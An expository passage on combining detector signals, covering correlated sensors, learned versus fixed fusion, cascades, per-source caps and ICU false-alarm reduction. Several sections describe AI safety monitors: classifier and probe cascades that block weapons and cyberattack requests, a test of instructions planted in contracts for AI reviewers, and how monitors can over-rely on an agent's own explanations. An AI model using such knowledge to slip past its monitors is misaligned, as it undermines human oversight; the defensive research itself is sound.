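The first complication is dependence. Suppose that A and C still err independently in real events, but that in harmless cases C fires half the time when A does, because the same disturbance sets off both. C's overall false-alarm rate stays at 5%, but the likelihood ratio when both fire falls from 288 to 28.8. At a base rate of 1%, the event then has a 23% chance of being real, while the formula for independent detectors gives 74%. A lone alarm also becomes stronger evidence, because a disturbance would often have set off the other detector too. C alone now scores 1.16, so at a threshold of 1 it becomes a trigger.

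In principle, a designer can work all this out. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the Chair–Varshney rule to dependent detectors by adding correlation coefficients for every pair, every triple and so on. Ten detectors require 1,013 coefficients for real events and another 1,013 for harmless cases. According to *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), finding the best solution is in general intractable if the designer must also choose how each sensor turns its measurements into a verdict. A trained model approximates the joint pattern from examples, so nobody has to specify the coefficients.

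Signal quality also varies from case to case. Suppose C is a camera whose false-alarm rate is 1% in good light and 9% in poor light, with half the cases in each. The average is still 5%, as before. But with A silent, C's alarm scores 2.13 in good light and −0.07 in poor light, so C should be a trigger only in good light. Thomopoulos and colleagues let each sensor send one or more extra bits reporting its confidence in its verdict, which brought performance close to that of a system with all the raw data. A trained model can take brightness, noise or a loose electrode as further inputs and learn how they affect a signal's reliability.

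How much to trust a source can also depend on the event, and a single fixed weight per source cannot capture that. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-oriented joint optimization of evidence fusion based on event-conditioned credibility*, give target recognition as an example: infrared sensors are good at recognising hot objects, millimetre-wave radar at metal ones, and low-frequency radar at plastic ones.

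They mainly criticize methods that judge a source by its agreement with the others. In one of their examples, a car has low oil pressure and five sensors report on three possible faults. Three sensors support the true fault at between 0.35 and 0.40. The fourth supports it at 0.70, and the fifth is faulty and supports a jammed valve at 0.70. Four earlier methods correctly ranked the faulty sensor last, but they ranked the fourth sensor, the most informative, second to last because its report also differed from the majority's. The methods' combined support for the true fault was between 0.66 and 0.79, so at least one method gave that fault less support than the fourth sensor did alone.

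Ma and colleagues instead judge each source separately under each possible event:

1. Start by treating all the events as equally probable.
2. For each event, give more credit to the sources whose reports come closest to full support for it.
3. Average each source's credit over the events, weighted by their current probabilities.
4. Combine the reports using those credits, which gives new probabilities for the events.
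5. Repeat until the probabilities settle.

Support for the true fault rose to 0.97. In a similar example with clearer reports, the faulty sensor began with the most credit, 0.349, but its credit fell to 0.011 within four rounds.

This procedure involves no training, and it is somewhat circular, since a source gains credibility by agreeing with a conclusion it helped produce. If most of the sensors had shared the fault, the same steps would probably have settled on the jammed valve. The paper's 120,000 random trials tested whether the procedure settles, and had no correct answer to check it against. The example therefore supports the idea that credibility should depend on the event more than it supports this method of calculating it. A model trained on labelled cases could learn the dependence directly, by estimating how each sensor behaves in each kind of event.

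### Unknown and changing statistics

The lemma assumes that the designer knows *P*₁ and *P*₀. Abdelkader and colleagues limit the optimality of the Chair–Varshney rule to fixed detectors whose errors are independent and whose rates are known. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds that the full version also needs the base rate and the costs of each error. Fixing a maximum false-alarm rate, as Neyman and Pearson did, avoids the need for the base rate and costs, but the designer still has to obtain the detectors' own rates.

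*Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes a system that learns how much weight to give each detector by counting how often that detector is right during operation. The system has no access to the true answer, so it checks each detector against the combined decision of all the others. This works when the detectors' errors are independent, but when several share an error, the system will count a detector that was right as wrong.

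*Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) compares rules for a designer who doesn't know how often the sensors detect a real event. One rule counts the alarms, and the paper says it is widely used because it is simple and requires no knowledge of the system. This supports fixed roles, because someone who doesn't know how the channels differ has no basis for weighting them unequally.

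Error rates can also drift after training. If A's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, an alarm from A alone should score −0.05, but the system keeps scoring it at 1.33 and acts on every such alarm. A fixed design that made A a trigger would fail in the same way. Fixed roles handle drift better only where the designer based them on something more stable than past error rates, such as the temperature at which a reactor's fuel fails.

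Larger models have the same problem. Abdelkader and colleagues warn that low training error does not establish the false-alarm rate with a new set of sensors or over a new communication channel. With learned fusion, the designer may not have to write down the probabilities, but must still assume that future cases will resemble the training data.

### Few real events to learn from

Harmless cases are usually plentiful, so false-alarm rates are easy to estimate. Detection rates are much harder to estimate because they can only be measured on real events. Estimating a 90% detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 140 real events. If one case in 10,000 is real, a developer would have to collect about 1.4 million cases to get enough events for just one detector. Ten yes-or-no detectors have 1,024 possible combinations of verdicts, most of which would never appear among 140 events.

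Small samples can also produce absurd weights. Suppose A misses 10% of real events and the developer has records of 20 such events. There is a 12% chance that A detected all 20. In that case the estimated miss rate is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the absence of a detection from A overrides every other signal. Statisticians avoid this by adding a fraction of a miss to the count, but then the weight depends heavily on the size of that fraction.

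Developers can make up for a shortage of real events by simulating more or by repeating the real ones in training. Repetition adds no new information, and it changes the base rate the model sees, so the developer has to reset the threshold afterwards. The imbalance also means that a developer can measure a trained system's false-alarm rate quite precisely before release, while its miss rate may remain little better than a guess. This is less of a problem with fixed roles, because engineers can test each channel without waiting for a disaster.

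### Leaning on the easy source

Even with enough data, training may not find the best rule. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz built an artificial problem in which a network learned the easy sensors and then took a very long time to learn the hard one. Recent experiments with real data show something similar.

In *UniMod*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect glaucoma from both photographs of the retina and doctors' notes. They used 7,000 patients for training and 2,000 for testing, about half of them with the disease. Almost every note contained the word "glaucoma", so they first removed the words that gave away the diagnosis. A second experiment used chest X-rays and radiologists' reports to detect fluid around the lungs. The results below are AUC scores, the probability that the model rates a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores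 0.5.

| Training | Glaucoma | Fluid around the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.734 | 0.909 |
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.961 |
| Both, trained jointly in the ordinary way | 0.716 | 0.908 |
| Both, slowing the dominant source (OGM-GE) | 0.835 | 0.918 |
| Both, reweighting the training objectives (G-Blend) | 0.837 | 0.919 |
| Both, each source also trained to answer alone (UniMod) | 0.850 | 0.966 |

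In both experiments, the jointly trained model did worse than either source alone. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model taking a shortcut, relying on the text because it is easier to learn from and neglecting the image. Removing the image from the joint glaucoma model lowered its score only from 0.716 to 0.703, while removing the text lowered it to 0.627.

The shortcut can't fully explain the joint model's poor performance, though. A model that relied only on the text should have scored about 0.814, as the text-only model did. The joint model had almost no training error but still did badly on new patients, so it had probably also memorised much of the training set.

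Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *SiMO*, for vehicles that share what their sensors detect. Their jointly trained model did worse than lidar alone, and they say that earlier systems of this kind stop working if the lidar fails. They argue that lidar measures three-dimensional shape directly, while the model has to infer it from camera images, so the lidar part learns faster and the camera part never learns to work by itself.

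Other results are more favorable to joint training. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 combinations of model and data set that use text and images. In 26 of them, the model trained on both sources outperformed a model trained on text alone when it had both, but did worse than the text-only model when the image was missing. Without the image, its score on the F1 scale, which runs to 100 and combines precision with the detection rate, fell by 4.74 points on average and by 20.29 points in the worst case. The losses tended to be larger in designs that mix the two sources more closely.

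*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that handle several kinds of media. When given only the text of multiple-choice questions about the media, every model beat the 25% expected from guessing, by 16 points on average. With the media included, average accuracy was about 73%, so the text alone accounts for roughly a third of the models' advantage over guessing.

Together, these experiments suggest that jointly trained systems usually use the harder source, though often less than they should, and that this underuse does the most damage when the easy source fails. The easy source is therefore an obvious one for an attacker to falsify. Similarly, a monitor that reads an AI agent's full record might learn to rely on the agent's own explanations because they are the easiest part to read.

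### Proposed remedies

Most remedies try to keep the model learning from each source at a similar pace. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes methods that shrink the training updates for the dominant source, methods that restart the part of the network that has fallen behind, and "modality dropout", which withholds a source at random during training so the model can't depend on it. After each pass through the data, *MILES* (2025) checks how much each source contributes and adjusts the learning rate of the dominant one.

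Balancing the pace at which a model learns from each source may not be enough. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), joint training can pass through a phase in which the model learns from only one source, and the resulting bias can remain after later adjustments to the updates. The X-ray results fit this, since both balancing methods scored well below text alone.

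Gu and colleagues had more success by requiring the model to give a diagnosis from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both. Their glaucoma model scored 0.813 without the image, almost the same as the text-only model, and 0.736 without the text, about the same as the image-only model. The gain from having both was more modest, at 0.036 over text alone for glaucoma and 0.005 for the X-rays.

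Wen and colleagues train each sensor's part of the network separately before joining them. Sui and colleagues repair the trained model by adjusting one layer to more closely resemble the same layer in a text-only model. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) treats the sources unequally by design. On one data set of text, audio and video, an ordinary symmetric design scored 69.4%, text alone scored 70.2%, and the asymmetric design scored 73.2%. The 0.8-point gap between the symmetric design and text alone is well within the variation between runs, and on a second data set the symmetric design beat text alone by almost four points.

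Several of these remedies borrow from the opposing approach. Training the model to predict from each source alone, or to do so before it combines them, is close to what Mobileye does with its separate channels, and it lets the developer test each source individually. The model still learns how to combine the sources, so it can give a reading more weight in good light than in poor light. But this training needs labelled events for every source. About half of the patients in each of the medical experiments had the disease, so the experiments don't show whether these methods would work for an event that happens once in 10,000 cases.

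## The case for learned scores inside fixed limits

Learned fusion uses information that fixed roles discard, but it needs many examples of real events, while fixed roles need few. A third kind of design combines the two. People fix what each signal may do, and training sets the scores and thresholds within those limits.

Some spam filters, such as SpamAssassin, come close to this. People write SpamAssassin's rules, and a simple trained model sets how many points each rule adds. According to Apache's published score file, a message counts as spam at 5 points by default, which gives roughly one false alarm in 2,500 harmless messages. A rule named ACT_NOW_CAPS adds only 0.1 points, so it can do little more than support other rules. But if training gave a rule 6 points, that rule would become a trigger, even if nobody intended it.

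The two main ways to prevent this are to arrange the signals in stages, so that an early signal can only pass a case on, and to cap the points any one source may add.

### Cascades

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses stages to stop people from getting its models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two versions. The first works as follows:

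1. A small classifier reads every exchange between a user and the model.
2. If its score is below a threshold, the exchange continues.
3. If the score is above the threshold, a classifier about three times as large reads the exchange too.
4. The larger classifier alone decides whether to block the answer.

The small classifier is an escalate-only signal. Its false alarms use some computing but don't by themselves cause refusals, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks. It flagged about 10% of all traffic. As a trigger, it would have refused all of those requests, whereas the whole system refused 0.036% of traffic.

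The second version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The model already produces these activations while writing its answer, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
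|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but not all of that saving comes from the staging. The first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. A factor of three came from a newer, better-optimized large classifier, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

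In the researchers' own comparison, the final system refused about a third less traffic than the older design, which refused 0.073%. The 87% drop that Anthropic reports is larger because it is measured from the original system, which refused 0.38%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the first cascade did. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the two cascades. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the first cascade's rate the expected number was 1.7.

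The second stage of the final system is a small example of learned fusion. For an escalated exchange, it adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe therefore does more than escalate. If the system refused at totals of zero or above, a probe score of 4 would lead to a refusal even with a classifier score of −4. The classifier has a more limited role because it reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can confirm or block a case but not start one. Cunningham and colleagues combined the two because their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

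That independence matters in any cascade that acts only when both stages flag a case (the "all" rule). Suppose the first stage catches 99% of real events and flags 10% of harmless cases, the second catches 95% and flags 0.5%, and their errors are independent. In a million cases with 100 real events, the second stage alone would catch 95 events and raise about 5,000 false alarms, while the cascade would catch 94 and raise about 500.

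If the first stage also raises every false alarm that the second stage raises, the cascade still produces 5,000 false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI systems that test computer security, describes two stages that use the same model with different prompts as "one detector with extra latency" and warns that their false alarms are likely to overlap in this way.

A model can still be a useful check on another from the same family. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested a cascade on legal contracts in which the other party might have planted instructions for an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 read every contract, and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 checked only those Haiku flagged. Haiku alone wrongly flagged 80% of contracts that contained a harmless instruction addressed to a machine. The cascade flagged none of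 them, still caught 90% of the main kind of planted instruction, and cost 6.5 times less than having Opus read everything.

Only raising the confidence required for a flag worked much worse. With a threshold of 95%, Haiku caught 84.4% of the planted instructions and still flagged 65% of the harmless ones. The test used 60 contracts of each type, so a count of zero could still mean a true rate of up to about 5%.

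### Deferring only the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind's researchers let the first stage settle clear cases in both directions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a probe to look for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. It has two thresholds:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system clears the prompt.
- Between the thresholds, a language model reads the prompt and decides.
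- At or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt without consulting the language model.

This structure applies the medical rule "believe the extreme" to a trained score. A very high probe score triggers action, while a middling score can only escalate. People chose this structure and the weight of each type of error, and the thresholds came from data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2.

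The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04%, while the probe had 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending about 8% of prompts from the probe to Flash brought the error below that of Flash alone, and a cascade of this kind cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because Flash's verdicts began to replace correct ones from the probe.

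The cost saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test results, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. The error measure is also weighted in a way that allows a low error despite many misses. On attack prompts that another AI model had disguised, Flash missed 21% and the probe missed 42%.

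A second stage that uses more compute can still perform worse than the first. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with a language model that reads the text of an AI agent's work. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the language model caught 72.7%. If the language model had to confirm every alarm from the probe at those settings, the two together could catch at most 72.7%. A designer should therefore assign the deciding role based on measured error rates rather than model size.

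### A language model with no say in the alarm

A designer can also use a model without treating its output as evidence at all. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025), in *AIRHILT*, built a flight simulator for testing systems that warn pilots and air traffic controllers of conflicts, such as two aircraft cleared to use the same runway. Their example system transcribes radio calls, detects aircraft in camera images and reads the positions that aircraft broadcast. Fixed rules then set the level of the alert:

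| Evidence | Level |
|---|---|
| The runway is occupied, and an aircraft is arriving or at most eight seconds away | Warning |
| A pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly, and there is activity on the runway | Caution |
| It is unclear which aircraft an instruction was for, and there is activity on the runway | Caution |
| None of these, but a combined evidence score is at least 0.75 | Caution |
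| None of these, but the combined score is at least 0.50 | Advisory |

A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, only writes the text of the alert. Its output cannot raise an alert or change an alert's level, so a danger it invents cannot set off a false alarm. It could still do harm by naming the wrong runway in a justified warning, so a model's output needs checking even when it is not used as evidence.

Garib and colleagues report how quickly the system responds but not how often it misses a conflict or raises a false alarm. In ten runs of each type of runway conflict, the first alert came an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Transcribing a radio call took 5.9 seconds.

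### Capping each source

The combined score in the last two rows of the table is 0.50*V* + 0.35*A* + 0.15*C*, where *V* is the evidence from the cameras, *A* the evidence from the radio and *C* the general context, each between 0 and 1. The cameras alone can add at most 0.50, which is enough for an advisory but not for a caution. The radio alone can add at most 0.35, which is not enough for either. A caution needs evidence from both the cameras and the radio, because the cameras and the context together reach only 0.65, and the radio and the context only 0.50.

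The same limit works with trained scores. If *s*ᵢ is the score that a model gives to source *i*, *c* is the cap and *T* is the action threshold, the system acts when

min(*s*₁, *c*) + min(*s*₂, *c*) + … ≥ *T*.

If the cap on each source's contribution, *c*, is less than the action threshold, *T*, no single source can trigger an action, however extreme its reading or large its learned weight. The cap has to apply to each source rather than each signal, because otherwise two signals from one camera could corroborate each other.

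An invented example illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of capping each source's score. Suppose two sources watch for an event that is real in one case in 1,000. Both give a strong reading in 80% of real events, only one does in 15%, and neither does in 5%. In the training data, one harmless case in 100,000 produced a strong reading from only one source, and none produced strong readings from both. A lone strong reading was 15,000 times as probable in a real event as in a harmless case, so its score is the natural logarithm of 15,000, or about 9.6. If each source's score is capped at 4 and the threshold for action is a total of 5, two strong readings trigger action with a total of 8, but one does not.

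Then one source develops a fault and gives a strong reading in 0.5% of harmless cases. A lone strong reading should now score only 3.4, but the trained model still gives it 9.6. In a million cases, with 1,000 real events, the results are:

| Rule | Events caught | False alarms, sources working | False alarms, one source faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 950 | 10 | 4,995 |
| Cap of 4 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

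The cap prevents nearly 5,000 false alarms when a source is faulty. But whether or not a source is faulty, it also makes the system miss 150 real events per million cases, the ones that only one source detects.

Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often sources fail. At this base rate, a threshold of 5 suits users who consider a miss about seven times as bad as a false alarm. For them, the cap is worthwhile only if the fault is present more than about a fifth of the time, which would make the sensor very unreliable. A cap is easier to justify against deliberate deception, because an attacker can time a false alarm to do the most damage.

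A lower limit similarly restricts vetoes. With a lower limit of −4, a detector's silence could subtract at most 4 points, even if the detector happened to catch every event in a small training set.

Together, the two limits restrict what an attacker can do with one captured source. If that source can add between −4 and 4 points and the threshold is 5, the attacker cannot start an action when the other sources total less than 1, and cannot block one when they total 9 or more. If they total at least 1 but less than 9, the attacker decides the outcome.

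### What the first stage misses

Supporters of learned fusion can object that a cascade never recovers an event that its first stage misses. If the first stage catches 95% of events, the whole system can catch no more than 95%, even with a perfect second stage.

The usual reply is to set the first threshold very low, since false alarms at that stage do little harm. This works as long as real events resemble those the designer used to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple linear probe on short prompts, then tested it on very long ones that contained a harmful request. At its chosen threshold, the probe missed 99% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. If a second stage had checked only the prompts this probe flagged at that threshold, the system would have missed at least 99%, however good the second stage was. A probe with a different structure, also trained only on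 short prompts, missed 3%.

A designer can look for such failures by sending a random sample of cleared cases to the second stage, but when events are rare, this takes many checks. If one case in 10,000 is real and the first stage flags 10% of harmless cases and misses 5% of real events, only about one cleared case in 180,000 is a missed event. Tests with planted events find gaps faster, but only the kinds the testers think of.

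### How to choose the limits

A second objection is that hand-set limits may be as arbitrary as fixed roles. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the trained scores are correct likelihood ratios, a cap cannot improve the system.

Defenders of caps can answer with another theorem, which covers the case where some of the data are wrong. The ordinary test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, and as *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) points out, one ratio close to zero or infinity can ruin the whole product. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber replaced each ratio Λ with

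max(*c*′, min(*c*″, Λ)),

which raises any ratio below *c*′ to *c*′ and lowers any ratio above *c*″ to *c*″. Suppose a share *ε* of the observations may come from any source at all. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that with the right limits, Huber's test has the best possible worst-case performance. A cap can therefore be the optimal rule for a designer who does not fully trust the data.

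However, the right limits depend on *ε*, which, according to *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015), nobody can estimate without knowing what the contamination looks like. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct cases in which slightly overestimating *ε* greatly increases the number of observations the test needs, and others in which slightly underestimating it makes the test no better than guessing, even with unlimited data. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a designer who can collect more data should err towards tighter limits.

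Huber's theorem also concerns many observations of the same kind. A designer who caps one of three different sensors is using the same idea, but the proof does not cover that case, especially if an attacker controls the sensor completely.

Supporters of fixed roles have the opposite complaint, that too much is still left to training. An investigator can check a two-of-three vote by hand, but not the trained classifier that makes the final decision in Anthropic's cascade. Retraining can also change which cases the system acts on without changing any of its stated limits. Defenders of learned scores reply that the limits still hold after retraining. An engineer can verify that no source adds more than 4 points, even without understanding how the model calculates those points. This check confirms the limit on each source, but it doesn't measure how well the system performs when several sources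 disagree.

Designers can also measure how much a limit worsens decisions and then adjust it. Many British hospitals use the Royal College of Physicians' National Early Warning Score, which gives each of six vital signs 0 to 3 points and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Its developers based the points on both an analysis of patient data and discussion among clinicians. A total of 5 calls for an urgent review and 7 for an emergency team, so no single vital sign can reach either threshold on its own.

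The developers worried that staff might ignore a patient with one extremely abnormal sign, so the original 2012 version treated a score of 3 on any one sign the same as a total of 5. A later analysis of a large set of records found that acting on a lone 3 would increase the workload by 40% and detect only 3% more patients who deteriorated. For the revised version, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (Royal College of Physicians, 2017) puts a lone 3 in a lower risk category than a total of 5. A lone 3 still prompts an urgent review on the ward, and a worried clinician can escalate care whatever the score.

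Designers can also adjust how many points each reading adds to the score. Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, tested a version for frail older patients. Geriatricians had redrawn the ranges for each vital sign and added a score for pain. Among 511 patients, with the threshold at 5 points, about 50% of the geriatric version's alarms came within 12 hours before a deterioration, compared with 37% for the original score. The geriatric version also detected more of the deteriorations.

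## Patient monitoring: does requiring confirmation silence real emergencies?

Intensive care monitors raise so many false alarms that staff stop reacting to them. For almost two decades, researchers have tried to fix this by using a second signal to check the first. This check removes many false alarms, but it can also remove real ones. How often that happens depends heavily on what the second signal is allowed to do and on which heart rhythm set off the alarm.

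### Why most alarms are false

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* reports that monitors at 77 intensive care beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. Of these, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Among the rhythm alarms checked, the share that were false ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal quivering of the heart, to 97% for an abnormally slow ventricular rhythm. Movement, even brushing one's teeth, can cause a false alarm. Some people's heartbeats are too small on certain leads (the different electrical views of the heart) for the monitor to count, so it reports a pause. A pacemaker can also widen each beat until it resembles a dangerous one.

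Even a true alarm may call for no action. The monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those for one patient whose implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, put false and irrelevant alarms together at 72% to 99% of all alarms.

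More recent figures are similar. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) reports that less than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, and *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) cites recent reviews in which up to 94% of alarms were non-actionable. Both draw on earlier counts, so they can't show whether newer monitors do better. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) provides a new count from a Kenyan newborn unit, where monitors raised 565,413 alarms, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less.

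Staff who hear this many alarms develop alarm fatigue. They respond more slowly, silence alarms without checking the patient, or switch them off. In a widely reported case from 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026) surveyed 92 nursing staff in São Paulo. In that survey, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response, and 17 of the 92 staff had experienced an adverse event related to an alarm. Because of alarm fatigue, a monitor that never suppresses anything can also cause missed emergencies, so it isn't automatically the safe choice.

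### Letting blood pressure cancel an alarm

A heart that has stopped cannot produce a normal pulse in an artery. Aboukhalil and colleagues based a rule on this, which Clifford, Long and colleagues (2008), in *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data*, describe. Reviewers first labelled 5,386 alarms for life-threatening rhythms as true or false. The rule then works as follows:

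1. When the electrical trace sets off an alarm, the program examines 20 seconds of the arterial pressure trace.
2. It scores how closely the pressure trace resembles that of a normal rhythm.
3. If the score is high and the pulse rate contradicts the alarm, the program cancels the alarm. Otherwise the alarm sounds.

The researchers tuned the thresholds for each type of alarm on one set of cases and tested them on another. The figure for lost tachycardia alarms comes from *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019).

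| Alarm | False before the check | False alarms removed | True alarms lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 90.7% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Extreme bradycardia (very slow) | 29.3% | 81.0% | 0% |
| Extreme tachycardia (very fast) | 23.1% | 63.7% | 0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 46.6% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 79.6% | 58.2% | 0% |

Overall, the rule removed 59.7% of false alarms. Just under a quarter of the alarms that still sounded were false.

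This rule uses blood pressure to veto an alarm, whereas the ten-bed unit's tachycardia alarm used it as corroboration. The alarm therefore still sounds if the pressure line is disconnected, which helps explain why the rule lost so few true alarms. However, the veto can't suppress false alarms for patients without an arterial line, who make up about a third of those in intensive care.

Ventricular tachycardia is the exception because some patients with this rhythm still pump enough blood to keep the pressure trace looking normal. Not all of the 9.4% of these alarms that are lost are emergencies, since most episodes end by themselves and a normal pulse is reassuring. But the rhythm can deteriorate, and the published figures don't show how many of the lost alarms came before a collapse. A cautious designer could let the pressure signal suppress the other four alarms but not this one, though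 the third of false tachycardia alarms that the rule now removes would then sound again.

The way alarms are labelled true or false can also make a pressure veto look safer than it is. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, reviewers could accept an unchanged arterial pressure as proof that a tachycardia alarm was false. If a pressure veto were tested against labels like these, some of the true alarms it cancelled would count as false.

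The same reviewers could diagnose 94% of alarms from the seven electrical leads alone, although the bedside screen shows only two. This suggests that monitors could do much better without a second source. But taking a majority vote of the leads would not work. In one patient, movement disturbed six of the seven leads and the breathing trace. A vote would have triggered a false alarm for a lethal rhythm, even though the one clean lead, the arterial pressure and the fingertip pulse all showed a normal rhythm.

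### Requiring several sensors to agree

*Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* tested the tachycardia alarm and four others for 85 days in a working unit. Each combined a blood pressure reading with other measurements. For example, the alarm for a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers required a 40% rise in heart rate and a 15% fall in arterial pressure within a minute. The ordinary alarms stayed on, so patients were still protected if the new ones missed an emergency.

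| Alarm | True | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rhythm from the upper chambers, with falling pressure | 171 | 41 | 9 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, with falling pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure of the left side of the heart | 34 | 8 | 1 |
| Pressure on the heart from outside | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Low blood volume | 8 | 21 | 2 |

About 70% of these alarms were real, far more than is usual in intensive care. They also caught 215 of 228 known events, or 94%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers relied on nurses and doctors to report missed events and left out patients who lacked the necessary sensors. The 171 true alarms in the first row came from only ten patients.

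The last two alarms did badly mostly because of one measurement, the pressure in a large vein near the heart. Drug infusions raise this reading, and a sensor at the wrong height can raise or lower it. The software allowed only one condition per measurement in each alarm, so the researchers could not also exclude impossible values.

Each required sensor also adds a way for the alarm to fail, because a disturbance in any one of them could hide a real event. The paper puts the failure rate of a combined alarm at no less than the sum of its sensors' artifact rates. Strictly, that sum is the upper limit on the chance that at least one sensor is disturbed. If three sensors are each disturbed 5% of the time, independently, that chance is 14.3%, close to the sum of 15%.

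### The 2015 challenge and trained models

PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, ran an open competition on reducing false alarms in 2015. Entrants received 750 alarms from three manufacturers' monitors, and the organizers kept another 500, from different patients, for a hidden test. Each recording had two ECG leads and at least one pulse signal, from an artery or a light sensor on the skin. Entrants had to judge whether each alarm was true, either at once or with 30 more seconds of data. Suppressing a true alarm was penalized five times as heavily as keeping a false one.

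Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, report that the winners removed 88% of false alarms but also 8% of true ones. With the extra 30 seconds, they removed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. Waiting half a minute therefore prevented most of the missed true alarms. That is a long time if the heart has stopped, but a monitor could show a quiet warning at once and sound the loud alarm later.

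Au-Yeung and colleagues later got better results on the hidden test with a random forest trained on features of each rhythm and measures of how clean each signal was. The model did poorly on extreme bradycardia, where it kept only 74% of true alarms. For that rhythm, they replaced it with a hand-set rule that chooses the cleanest signal and accepts the alarm if its slowest four beats run below 46 a minute. The rule kept 97% of true bradycardia alarms but removed 62% of false ones, down from 74% with the model.

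Au-Yeung and colleagues made this change after seeing the first test result, so the improvement may partly reflect hindsight. But they say the test patients differed from the training patients for bradycardia, and in this case a simple rule held up better than a trained model. Their final system still suppressed 12% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms.

Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah (2020), in *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction*, trained a separate neural network on each of three signals (the electrical trace, arterial pressure and skin pulse). They then froze the three networks and trained a small classifier to combine them. On the 220 public recordings that had all three signals, the combined system missed 6% of true alarms, while the network trained on the electrical trace alone missed 27%.

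| Method | False alarms removed | True alarms lost |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge winners, at once | 88% | 8% |
| Challenge winners, 30 seconds later | 80% | 1% |
| Au-Yeung and colleagues, at once | 85% | 5% |
| Au-Yeung and colleagues, 30 seconds later | 87% | 2% |
| Mousavi and colleagues, at once | 92% | 6% |

The last row is the least certain because Mousavi and colleagues did not have the hidden test set, and their 220 recordings contained only 37 true alarms. A loss of 6% is therefore about two alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. For ventricular tachycardia, the rhythm that causes problems for the pressure veto, the loss was about 6% both with the electrical trace alone and with all three signals, so adding the pulse signals made almost no difference.

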